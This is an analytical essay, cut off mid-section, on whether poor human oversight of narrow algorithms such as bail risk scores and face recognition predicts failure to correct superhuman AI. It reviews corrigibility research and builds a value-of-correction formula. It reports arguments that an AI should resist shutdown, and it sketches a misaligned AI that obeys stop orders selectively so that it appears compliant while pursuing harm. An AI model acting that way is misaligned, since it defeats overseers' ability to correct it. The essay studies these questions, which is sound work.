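# Does failed human oversight of algorithms predict failed correction of superhuman AI?

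## The inference from algorithms to superhuman AI

Human oversight of algorithms means that a person reviews a computer program's output and may approve, change or reject it. Governments rely heavily on it. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Washington State allows face recognition in high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. Researchers have studied for over forty years how well people do this, and many of their findings are discouraging. Researchers in a separate field, AI safety, study how people could keep the power to correct AI systems more capable than any human expert. If people oversee simple programs badly, one might infer that they would oversee a superhuman AI no better, and that the power to correct it would be worth little.

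*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. It gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. A risk assessment algorithm has scored the defendant and recommends release. The judge reads the score alongside the case file, then follows the recommendation or rejects it.

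At a hypothetical company, an AI system runs drug research better than any of the chemists. The operators see that it has cancelled a line of experiments they thought promising and ordered a large batch of an unfamiliar compound. It supplies a forty-page justification, but none of them can follow all the chemistry. They can halt the system, which would ruin months of work if the justification is sound, or let it carry on. Unlike the judge, they also worry that the system might not stop if they try to halt it.

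The risk score is a *narrow algorithm*, a program that makes one kind of prediction or decision. The judge is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or may overrule each of a system's outputs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. A *superhuman AI* outperforms the best human experts at the tasks on which people oversee it. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between a system and its overseers. Overseers hold a *correction right* if they have the standing power to stop, reverse or change what an AI system does. An AI system has *corrigibility* if it lets its overseers correct it and does not work against them.

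Three quantities describe how well correction works. The *catch rate* (h) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops or corrects. The *false override rate* (f) is the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly stops or changes. *Compliance* (s) is the probability that an ordered correction takes effect. False overrides are easy to overlook. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for singling out automation bias in its article on human oversight, because measures against that bias may teach overseers to discount sound outputs.

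Errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A competent person can recognise a *flagrant error* by looking at the output or its effects, but would need skill, time or tools they lack to recognise a *subtle error*. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers, usually with help from AI, judge stronger systems.

### The argument in steps

The inference runs as follows:

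1. People often fail to correct narrow algorithms: they miss errors and overrule sound advice.
2. The causes of these failures persist, or grow, as systems become more capable.
3. A correction right is worth only what its holders can do with it.
4. So a correction right over a superhuman AI would be worth little, and corrigibility, which secures that right, buys little safety.

No known publication states all four steps together. Different people accept different steps, and some of the strongest support for the premises comes from people who reach a different conclusion.

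Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with the research and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) brings his finding into a discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results of research on human oversight as mixed. Green still wants governments to pursue correction, by having agencies justify an algorithm in writing and the public review that justification before anyone uses the algorithm.

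Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the fullest case that the causes grow, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Someone overseeing a risk score has one output to check. Someone overseeing a chatbot has to check long text or code that often has no single correct answer, and someone overseeing an agent has to check intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can review them. They add what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready when most needed. They propose redesigning the work around the overseer, with deliberate pauses, staff rotation and practice to maintain skills. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports a more basic worry, that people build many of these systems to outperform human experts, which makes it unclear what the expert's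 veto adds.

*Against Corrigibility* (2026), a LessWrong essay, questions corrigibility itself. It compares a superintelligent AI to an adult in a world of children and argues that a system able to plan as well as people has no good reason to defer to them. Its larger concern is that whoever has the right to correct the AI may use that right to seize power. One commenter argued that a self-driving car should keep a child from hitting its stop button, and that an AI that foresees the effects of a shutdown better than its operators should similarly avoid being shut down. Another replied with the example of a buggy prototype that predicts a plague of giant moon frogs if anyone turns it off. The experts want to see that false belief, but they also want the machine to stop anyway so that they can repair it. This is a good reply, but it relies on an obvious error, and weak overseers do the least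 damage when errors are obvious.

A comment by Wei Dai under *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) comes closest to the full conclusion. He imagines an AI with a skewed grasp of moral philosophy that honestly believes its user should adopt some moral view. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, detects nothing wrong and ends up convinced of a mistake, so the user never corrects the AI even though it cooperates throughout. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want and leaves them at no disadvantage compared with reflecting on their own, but he did not hope for one that removes the possibility of moral error. He thereby concedes Wei Dai's case and sets a lower standard for correction.

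None of these doubts about corrigibility is based on studies of risk scores or face recognition. The inference from algorithms to superhuman AI connects those studies to the work on corrigibility, and that connection needs checking.

### Five links in a correction

A correction succeeds only if five things happen in order.

| Link | The judge | The operators |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | sees that something about the score is odd | spot the cancelled experiments among thousands of actions |
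| Judging | works out whether the score is wrong | work out whether the justification holds |
| Deciding | chooses to depart from it | choose to halt the system despite the cost |
| Acting | signs a different order | give the command in time |
| Complying | the order stands; a score cannot resist | the system stops, along with any copies or helpers it has started |

A low catch rate does not show which step of oversight failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing, judging, deciding and acting each succeed 80 percent of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded. The overseer then corrects only about 41 percent of errors, although no single step looks bad. The remedy depends on which steps fail. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that further review helps when reviewers are merely fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to find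 a given type of failure. Speed is a separate obstacle. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to intervene.

Studies of narrow algorithms test noticing, judging, deciding and acting. They provide almost no evidence about compliance, because a risk score cannot stop a judge from signing an order. Corrigibility research focuses mainly on compliance. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible AI as one that tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' power to correct it as it builds new systems. Nayebi (2026) restates these requirements, putting shutdown on request first. One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the AI a compensating reward whenever a shutdown order arrives, calibrated so that the AI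 is indifferent to whether the order comes. This does not help people decide when to give the order.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the division precise. In their model H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the system has shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human. They call an AI *obedient* if a request always works:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

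The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the AI continue is worse in expectation than stopping it:

E[U | information] < E[U if shut down | information] ⇒ H = 0

The AI is *cautious* if shutting it down leaves the human no worse off than a neutral level, set at zero. Carey and Everitt prove from these three conditions that the expected value of the whole arrangement is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the AI to stop and the obedient AI does. The arrangement is therefore at least as good as always shutting the AI down, which has a value of at least zero because the AI is cautious.

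Without vigilance, the proof fails. An AI can be perfectly obedient under an overseer who never gives an order, and the outcome can still be arbitrarily bad. The third premise of the inference is therefore sound, but it is weaker than it looks, because vigilance is defined relative to the information the human has. An overseer who understands almost nothing can still be vigilant by asking for shutdown whenever in doubt, though this causes many needless shutdowns. The right requires partly insight and partly a readiness to stop the AI without it. The drug company's operators might have that readiness even if they can't understand the chemistry.

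The links can also affect one another. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person values by watching what that person does. Carey and Everitt note that such an AI may ignore instructions from someone who acts less than rationally. In this setting, the overseer's poor judgment also lowers the AI's compliance.

Correcting an AI may mean halting or retraining a whole system, which most studies of narrow algorithms did not test. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes corrigibility as an AI's tendency to let humans change its values.

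### What corrigibility includes

The last step of the inference is that corrigibility is of little use because the overseers are weak. Whether this step holds depends on how broadly corrigibility is defined. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the term in the broadest possible sense, in contrast to narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. His corrigible AI helps him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed about what it does and avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, keep resources and effective control, and ensure that his AI systems continue to do all this.

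On the narrow reading, corrigibility only makes the AI comply with correction, which doesn't help an overseer who fails to notice a problem. On Christiano's reading, the AI also helps its overseers notice and judge problems. It would have told the operators about the cancelled experiments before they found out by chance, and looked for a form of the justification that they could test. How well people oversee a risk score that comes with no such help is then a poor guide to how well they would oversee this kind of AI.

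Christiano thinks corrigibility is achievable because an AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they do not want it to lie to them, and because a roughly corrigible AI would help correct its remaining faults. Others doubt this. Armstrong imagines a valet who brings family photo albums to an ageing billionaire as he writes his will. The billionaire will not get through them all, so the albums the valet puts on top influence what he writes. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires solving the problem of what people value, and that corrigibility adds little once that problem is solved. In 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that gives an AI reason to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that today's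 companies could make corrigible behaviour survive the transition to superintelligence.

A defender of the inference can fairly object that Christiano builds the solution into his definition. That is a reason to choose one meaning and use it consistently, which people on both sides fail to do. Some optimists show that a system shuts down on command, then assume it also keeps its overseers informed. Some pessimists treat judges' misreading of risk scores as evidence against an AI designed to help its overseers understand it.

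### Three strengths of "predicts"

The claim that failed oversight of algorithms *predicts* failed correction of superhuman AI can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The boldest claim is that failure rates carry over, so if overseers caught a third of a risk score's errors, they would catch about a third of a superhuman AI's. This requires catch rates to be fairly stable across tasks, tools and kinds of error. Mixed results among narrow algorithms already count against that, and a risk score differs far more from a months-long research programme than from another risk score. Writers who cite a percentage from a courtroom or laboratory when discussing superhuman AI are usually making this claim, often without arguing that the percentage would still apply.

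A more careful claim is that the same causes of failed oversight will operate with superhuman AI, but at unknown rates. Automation bias is a human tendency, so it will presumably affect people's oversight of any system. Loss of skill may carry over too. But each cause needs to be checked separately, since an AI that explains itself, or an overseer with more time, could weaken one cause without affecting another. This version of the claim relies mostly on Mitchell and colleagues, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

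The most modest of the three claims is that the record shifts the burden of proof. Green argues that government agencies should produce evidence that human oversight works before they count it as a safeguard. By the same standard, anyone who offers "the operators can always halt it" as a reason for confidence in an AI system would need evidence that such operators, with the tools and time they will really have, give the order when it is needed. This claim needs the least support because it does not assume that overseers will fail, only that nobody may take their success for granted. It cannot by itself establish that a correction right is worth little, because an untested safeguard may still work.

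## What went wrong when people oversaw algorithms

The evidence against human oversight comes from bail courts, police trials and online experiments. The causes of failure in these settings may carry over to a superhuman AI more than the failure rates do. For example, if an officer missed a false face match because she had no time to compare two photographs, overseers of other systems who lack time will probably miss errors too. But more time would not have helped her if she missed it because the two faces were hard to tell apart.

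### What governments ask of overseers

Green surveyed 41 laws, pieces of official guidance and papers about disputed US risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He found that they prescribe three forms of oversight, and he thinks none of them works.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Green considers these restrictions the weakest. In courts and child welfare offices, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes nothing. Elsewhere, an agency can escape it by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review, but only after the harm has happened, and many of those harmed won't know they can ask.

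Another fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. The maker of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, encourages staff to override it where appropriate. Green objects that people mostly override algorithms in the wrong cases. He also finds the legal reasoning in *State v. Loomis* circular. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to consult it.

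The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green identifies three components: the authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges have long had the authority to disagree, with poor results. Explanations of an algorithm's output often make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also shift their attention towards whatever the algorithm highlights. In a simulation of government lending, a risk score made participants more cautious, and they granted 8.3 percent less aid.

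These findings apply only to human oversight as Green narrowly defines it. A footnote excludes public task forces and similar bodies that govern an algorithm as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many outputs over time and retrains or redesigns the system. Nearly all the evidence concerns real-time oversight.

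Legislators still rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

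### Overseers who could not tell

Some overseers look carefully and still cannot separate good outputs from bad ones. The best-known experiments on this recruited ordinary people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested before trial if released. One group also saw a risk score, but its predictions were less accurate than the score. Across the experiment, more confident people tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

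A larger experiment followed, which Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Each person saw 40 cases under one of six conditions. Some had no risk score. Others saw it as a plain number, as an answer already filled in, after making their own estimate, with an explanation, or with the true outcome revealed after each prediction. The researchers scored every prediction by the rule

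score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. Participants in the bail setting averaged 0.768 and the algorithm 0.803. Every way of showing the algorithm's prediction improved on unaided judgment, except the one that revealed outcomes, and asking people for their own estimate first worked best. Yet participants could not reliably judge how well they or the algorithm were doing. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, report that in all but one case people did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

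The gap between 0.768 and 0.803 shows less than it may seem to. About 32 percent of the sampled defendants broke the terms of their release. By the same scoring rule, someone who answered "30 percent" for every defendant without reading the profiles would have scored about 0.78, which beats the average participant and comes close to the algorithm. The profiles contained little that predicts behaviour. Participants also saw only the facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender, so they had almost nothing else to check its predictions against. The experiment shows that people without independent information cannot tell when to trust a prediction. It does not measure how often people catch errors, because no individual prediction in it can be called an error. A risk score of 30 percent is not wrong just because the defendant fails to appear.

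Another pair of experiments came closer, because the second one falsified the scores. In the first, 225 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would offend again. They were right 54.2 percent of the time unaided, 51.0 percent when they saw the genuine COMPAS score and 53.5 percent when the score came with a warning about possible racial bias. These differences could easily be chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time, but seeing its scores did not make the workers more accurate. The second experiment lowered every score by three points on a ten-point scale for one group and raised every score by three for another. The workers' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones.

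People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. This undermines oversight because it pulls the overseer's own judgment toward the error they should catch. Professional training may not prevent it. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges roll rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, while those who rolled a high number gave eight.

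### Overseers who did not look

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. A *commission error* is following the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Suppose police officers watch a crowd with the help of a face recognition camera. If the camera fails to flag a wanted man and the officers therefore overlook a face they would otherwise have recognised, they make an omission error. If the camera flags a stranger and they stop him although he is plainly twenty years too old, they make a commission error. A person who responds only to alerts cannot correct errors that don't trigger one. Green notes that training and explicit instructions to verify the system do not remove the bias.

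*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examined the force's use of live face recognition. According to Davies (2019), the researchers had access to six of the ten trials, in which the system produced 42 matches, and only eight of these were correct with "absolute confidence". Green adds that officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Davies also relays a claim that 81 percent of the people flagged were innocent, but this treats every unconfirmed match as false. Even so, officers clearly believed the system far too often. It is unclear whether they barely compared the faces or compared them carefully and were fooled.

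The cause is easier to see in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a clearly incorrect face recognition match. It was the first known case of its kind in the United States. A careful check would have caught the error. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and disciplined the people involved. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96 percent of the time. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Disciplining a detective does little if the department keeps sending detectives matches that are nearly all false.

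Sometimes a person stops watching because the job gives them nothing to do. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes how a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and its operator had stopped supervising it. It alerted the operator to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for anyone to act. The piece also reports successes, in which drivers took over from autonomous cars in time and child welfare workers corrected a faulty score.

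Overseers can work hard and still look in the wrong place, though. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, describes participants who ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A supervisor who counted tests and minutes would have rated them diligent. But they did not know what they needed to see, so they belong with the overseers who could not tell when the algorithm was wrong.

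### Overseers with reasons to agree or refuse

An overseer can also knowingly accept a bad output, or reject a sound one, because of the consequences she would face herself. The Minneapolis Fed describes this problem for bail judges. If a judge releases someone who then fails to appear, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have appeared. This pushes judges towards detention whatever they think of the algorithm.

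An algorithm's recommendation can change how much blame a person faces for a visible mistake. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Her explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can point to the recommendation. A doctor has a similar reason to follow a recommended procedure, because if she departs from it, she alone will answer for a bad result. Agreement with the algorithm therefore doesn't show that the judge or doctor thinks it is right.

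Albright's result shows that the design of the job can change decisions substantially without changing anyone's ability to judge. It does not show that judges accepted recommendations they knew to be wrong, and more lenient decisions in borderline cases may even be better.

Judges in Kentucky routinely overruled a risk assessment tool, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. In 2011 the state began requiring them to consult the tool before deciding on pretrial release. Green and Chen report that it recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back towards its old level.

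It is hard to tell whether overrides like these are mistakes, because a court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if it releases him. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to get around this problem and applied them to bail decisions. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The data come from one US city (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*), so the exact share may not hold elsewhere. Bail judges also balance considerations that a risk score leaves out, and a measure of predictive accuracy doesn't capture how well they do this.

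*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. So the failure is common but not universal, even among people who do the same job with the same tool. An average over all judges hides this difference. A court that could identify the judges who do better could let only them override the algorithm.

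Overrides can also introduce prejudice. In the Mechanical Turk experiment with 554 people, participants were 36.4 percent more likely to rate a defendant as riskier than the algorithm did when the defendant was Black. Green cites evidence that real judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An agency that adds human review to remove an algorithm's bias may therefore add the reviewer's bias to it.

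### Experts and planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured catch rates more directly than most earlier work, because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. Their system uses a language model to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

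After screening out unclear cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of these and with 10 percent of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors when the planted score was two points off and 55 percent when it was four points off. They noticed 51 percent of cases of undeserved praise and 40 percent of cases of undeserved criticism. The researchers had kept only errors that someone could verify from the video itself, so experts would presumably catch fewer errors that require outside knowledge.

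The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 percent of them after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. But leaving a rating unchanged was often the right response to a false score, because each expert had rated independently before seeing the AI's score, which had no effect unless the expert adopted it. Ignoring a faulty score was therefore unlike the failure of a judge who spots a faulty recommendation and signs it anyway. The study is a useful measure of noticing and judging, but it provides little evidence about deciding.

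### Why override rates mislead

The commonest mistake in reading this record is to treat a low override rate as proof that oversight has failed. Nobody should overrule a sound system often. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

where h is the catch rate and f the false override rate. Take a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time. A perfect overseer catches every error, rejects nothing else and overrules 2 percent of outputs. An overseer who picks 2 percent of outputs at random and rejects them without reading any has exactly the same override rate, but catches only one error in fifty. Someone who performed as the video experts did, with h at 0.44 and f at 0.10, would object to almost 11 percent of outputs. She would look the most vigilant of the three, yet she would miss more than half the errors, and over 90 percent of her objections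 would be to sound outputs.

Regulators have made this mistake too. Green describes guidance from a European data protection body and from Britain's Information Commissioner warning that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Kentucky's judges would easily pass that test. Vendors and agencies rely on the same idea when they cite overrides as evidence that staff are exercising judgment. Journalists and report writers make the mistake when they say how often people followed a system but not how often the system was right.

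Finding h and f takes more work, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers can plant errors, falsify scores or wait for outcomes, and each method has drawbacks. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, a far higher error rate than most working systems would have, and people may watch differently when errors are rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the research more broadly for consisting largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between it and what overseers actually do.

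Green proposes to stop relying on the person at the end of the process. If officials expect an algorithm to need many overrides, they should improve it or not use it. Under his proposal of *institutional oversight*, an agency must first show that the algorithm is acceptable at all, that it is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. It must then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body reviews the results before the agency adopts the algorithm, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency keeps monitoring the algorithm afterwards. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece similarly proposes making randomised trials of human oversight part of the approval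 of high-risk systems in Europe.

This moves most of the correction to a point where people have more time and better data, but someone still has to know what a good result looks like. A court can compare a risk score with thousands of past cases, but the drug company's operators have no comparable records for a research programme that nobody has run before.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The table sorts the cases by cause and by the link in the correction that broke.

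| Cause | Broken link | Cases | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not tell | Judging | Workers whose ratings followed falsified COMPAS scores; experts who passed planted errors in the study by Dong and colleagues; programmers who ran the wrong tests | The overseer's skill and information |
| Did not look | Noticing, and acting when the alert comes too late | The Detroit arrest; the operator of the self-driving car | Job design: time, workload, monotony |
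| Had reason not to object | Deciding | Bail judges whom a lenient recommendation may shield from blame | Job design: who answers for a mistake |
| Objected wrongly | Judging and deciding | Most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues; probably many of Kentucky's overrides | Both: skill at choosing when to override, and pressure towards harsh decisions |

London's officers could go in either of the first two rows. No case in the table involves compliance.

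The last column matters most for the inference to superhuman AI. An employer can give overseers more time, rotate them, or stop punishing them for visible mistakes without making them any cleverer. Failures of that kind will recur if a company copies the same bad working conditions, but a more capable AI doesn't make them inevitable. "Could not tell" depends on what the overseer knows compared with what the task demands, so better working conditions can only partly prevent it. This is the cause that most plausibly carries over to an AI that outperforms every human expert. It is also the cause for which the risk-score experiments are the weakest guide, because they used laypeople and profiles that predicted very little.

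The two kinds of failure can be told apart by giving the same overseers the same outputs again, with ample time and no penalty for objecting. If they now catch the errors, the conditions of the job caused the failure; otherwise, they lack the skill or the information. Few of the studies included this comparison, so several entries in the table are informed guesses.

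## When a right to correct is worth having, and what higher stakes change

Whether an overseer is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how many errors she catches. If stopping a harmful action would save a town's water supply and stopping a sound one would waste an afternoon, even an overseer who misses most errors is worth having. If stopping a sound action would do serious harm, an overseer who catches most errors can still do more harm than good. Arguing that the right to correct superhuman AI is worth little because overseers of algorithms often fail leaves out these differences in harm.

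### The value of a single correction

Suppose an AI system is about to act. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss that people prevent by stopping a harmful action, and C the loss they cause by stopping a sound one.

With probability p the action is harmful. The overseer then orders a stop with probability h, the catch rate, and the order takes effect with probability s, the compliance. The gain is L, so this branch contributes s·p·h·L on average. With probability 1 − p the action is sound. The overseer wrongly orders a stop with probability f, the false override rate, and if the order takes effect it costs C. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the value of the right for one action:

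value = s × [p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C]

As long as the system complies at least sometimes, the right is worth having when the bracket is positive, which requires

L / C > (1 − p)·f / (p·h)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It multiplies (1 − p)/p, the number of sound actions per harmful one, by f/h, the false override rate divided by the catch rate. The ratio rises when harmful actions are rarer or the overseer's judgment is worse.

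The numbers in these three cases are invented. The last column gives the result if someone simply stopped every action, with full compliance.

| Case | p | h | f | L | C | Value before compliance | Break-even L/C | Stopping everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.07 | 4.5 | −0.80 |
| High stakes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | +1.91 | 4.5 | +9.10 |
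| Rare, subtle harm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | −0.08 | about 5,000 | about 0 |

In the low-stakes case, the overseer stops a fifth of the harmful actions, but she also stops a tenth of the sound ones, which are nine times as common. Her mistakes do more harm than her catches prevent. In the high-stakes case, her judgment is just as poor and only L has changed, but the right to correct is now clearly worth having. A catch rate of 20 percent therefore cannot by itself show that a correction right is worthless.

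In the last case, harm is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, and the right to correct still makes things worse overall. There are 999 sound actions for every harmful one, and the overseer is five times as likely to stop a sound action as a harmful one, so harm would have to be 999 × 5 = 4,995 times as bad as a needless stop for the right to break even. Sceptics have this situation in mind when they imagine a superhuman AI whose rare errors look just like its good ideas.

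Measured rates can illustrate the same formula. In a study by Dong and colleagues, teachers who checked an AI's ratings of videos objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. If people with those rates oversaw a system that was wrong 2 percent of the time, they would break even once an error did about 11 times as much harm as a needless objection. For a system that was wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio would have to be about 227. The overseers are equally accurate in both cases, so oversight is harder to justify when the system makes fewer errors.

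### Leaving it alone or stopping everything

A positive value means only that having the overseer is better than having no oversight. In the high-stakes case she is worth 1.91, but stopping every action would be worth 9.10. When one action in ten does a hundred units of damage, shutting the system down is more sensible than relying on an overseer who lets four-fifths of the harmful actions through.

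The overseer with h = 0.2 and f = 0.1 beats both alternatives only when L/C is between 4.5 and about 10. Below that range it is better to leave the system alone, and above it to stop everything. An overseer with the teachers' rates would beat both between about 2 and 14. Better judgment widens the range of stakes over which running the system with an overseer makes sense.

The overseer in the last case has no such range. Her h is lower than her f, so an order from her is evidence that the action was sound. At any ratio of L to C, either ignoring the system or halting it does at least as well as letting her choose.

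Anyone who sets L at the extinction of humanity can put almost any overseer past break-even, as long as h is above zero. But the same L makes stopping everything look even better, so the argument supports not running the system at all, rather than running it under a weak overseer and counting the overseer as a safeguard.

People who hold a correction right can, however, use it to stop everything. If the operators in the drug company example decide that they understand too little, they can halt the programme without judging each step of the research. Carey and Everitt's condition of vigilance allows for this readiness to stop without insight. The right can then be worth a great deal even to unskilled overseers, provided that they know how little they understand, have some idea of the danger and will accept the losses from stopping. A company with a profitable AI system will find the last condition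 hardest to meet.

The operators could also reduce the loss from a needless stop. In the low-stakes case, suppose they can pause the system and resume it later, so that this loss falls from 1 to 0.01. The value of the right to correct then rises from −0.07 to about +0.02, even though the operators are no better at spotting errors. A company can design for this by saving its work often and dividing long programmes into parts that can be paused.

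### When compliance makes things worse

Compliance multiplies the whole bracket, so in the low-stakes case a system that obeys half the orders loses 0.035 per action, and one that obeys all of them loses 0.07. If overseers do more harm than good, a more obedient AI gives them more opportunity to do harm. The sceptic's strongest claim is that corrigibility would do net harm under some overseers, which goes further than saying it adds little safety.

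Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves more generally that meeting the formal conditions for corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to have a positive expected benefit. Nayebi nevertheless designs an AI that puts deference first. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task well. The AI waits even for an overseer who often errs. The proof that this design benefits people overall depends on assuming that the overseer is vigilant and that a shutdown is harmless on average. The sceptic doubts the first assumption because of low h and high f.

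But the claim applies only where the bracket is negative, and people can often raise the bracket's value by making stops less disruptive or letting fewer people order them. If a company finds that its night shift is halting sound experiments, it can require a second signature for a halt, so it doesn't need an AI that decides for itself which orders to ignore.

The formula also assumes that an AI is as likely to comply when its action is harmful as when it is sound, which may not be true of a misaligned AI. In the high-stakes case, if the system always stopped when its action was sound, but only 4 percent of the time when its action was harmful, because it was pursuing the harmful outcome and worked around the order, its overseers would see it obey about 83 percent of their orders. Yet the value of the right to correct it would fall from 1.91 to −0.01, because nearly all the orders it obeyed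 would be mistaken orders to stop sound actions. A test of whether an AI shuts down on request is of little use unless it includes cases where the AI has a reason to continue.

### The off-switch game

The formula fixes s in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would choose to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot doesn't know U, but it aims to do what is best for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

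Write π(U) for the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead, and E for the average over what the robot believes about U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is what the robot expects if it waits. The second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

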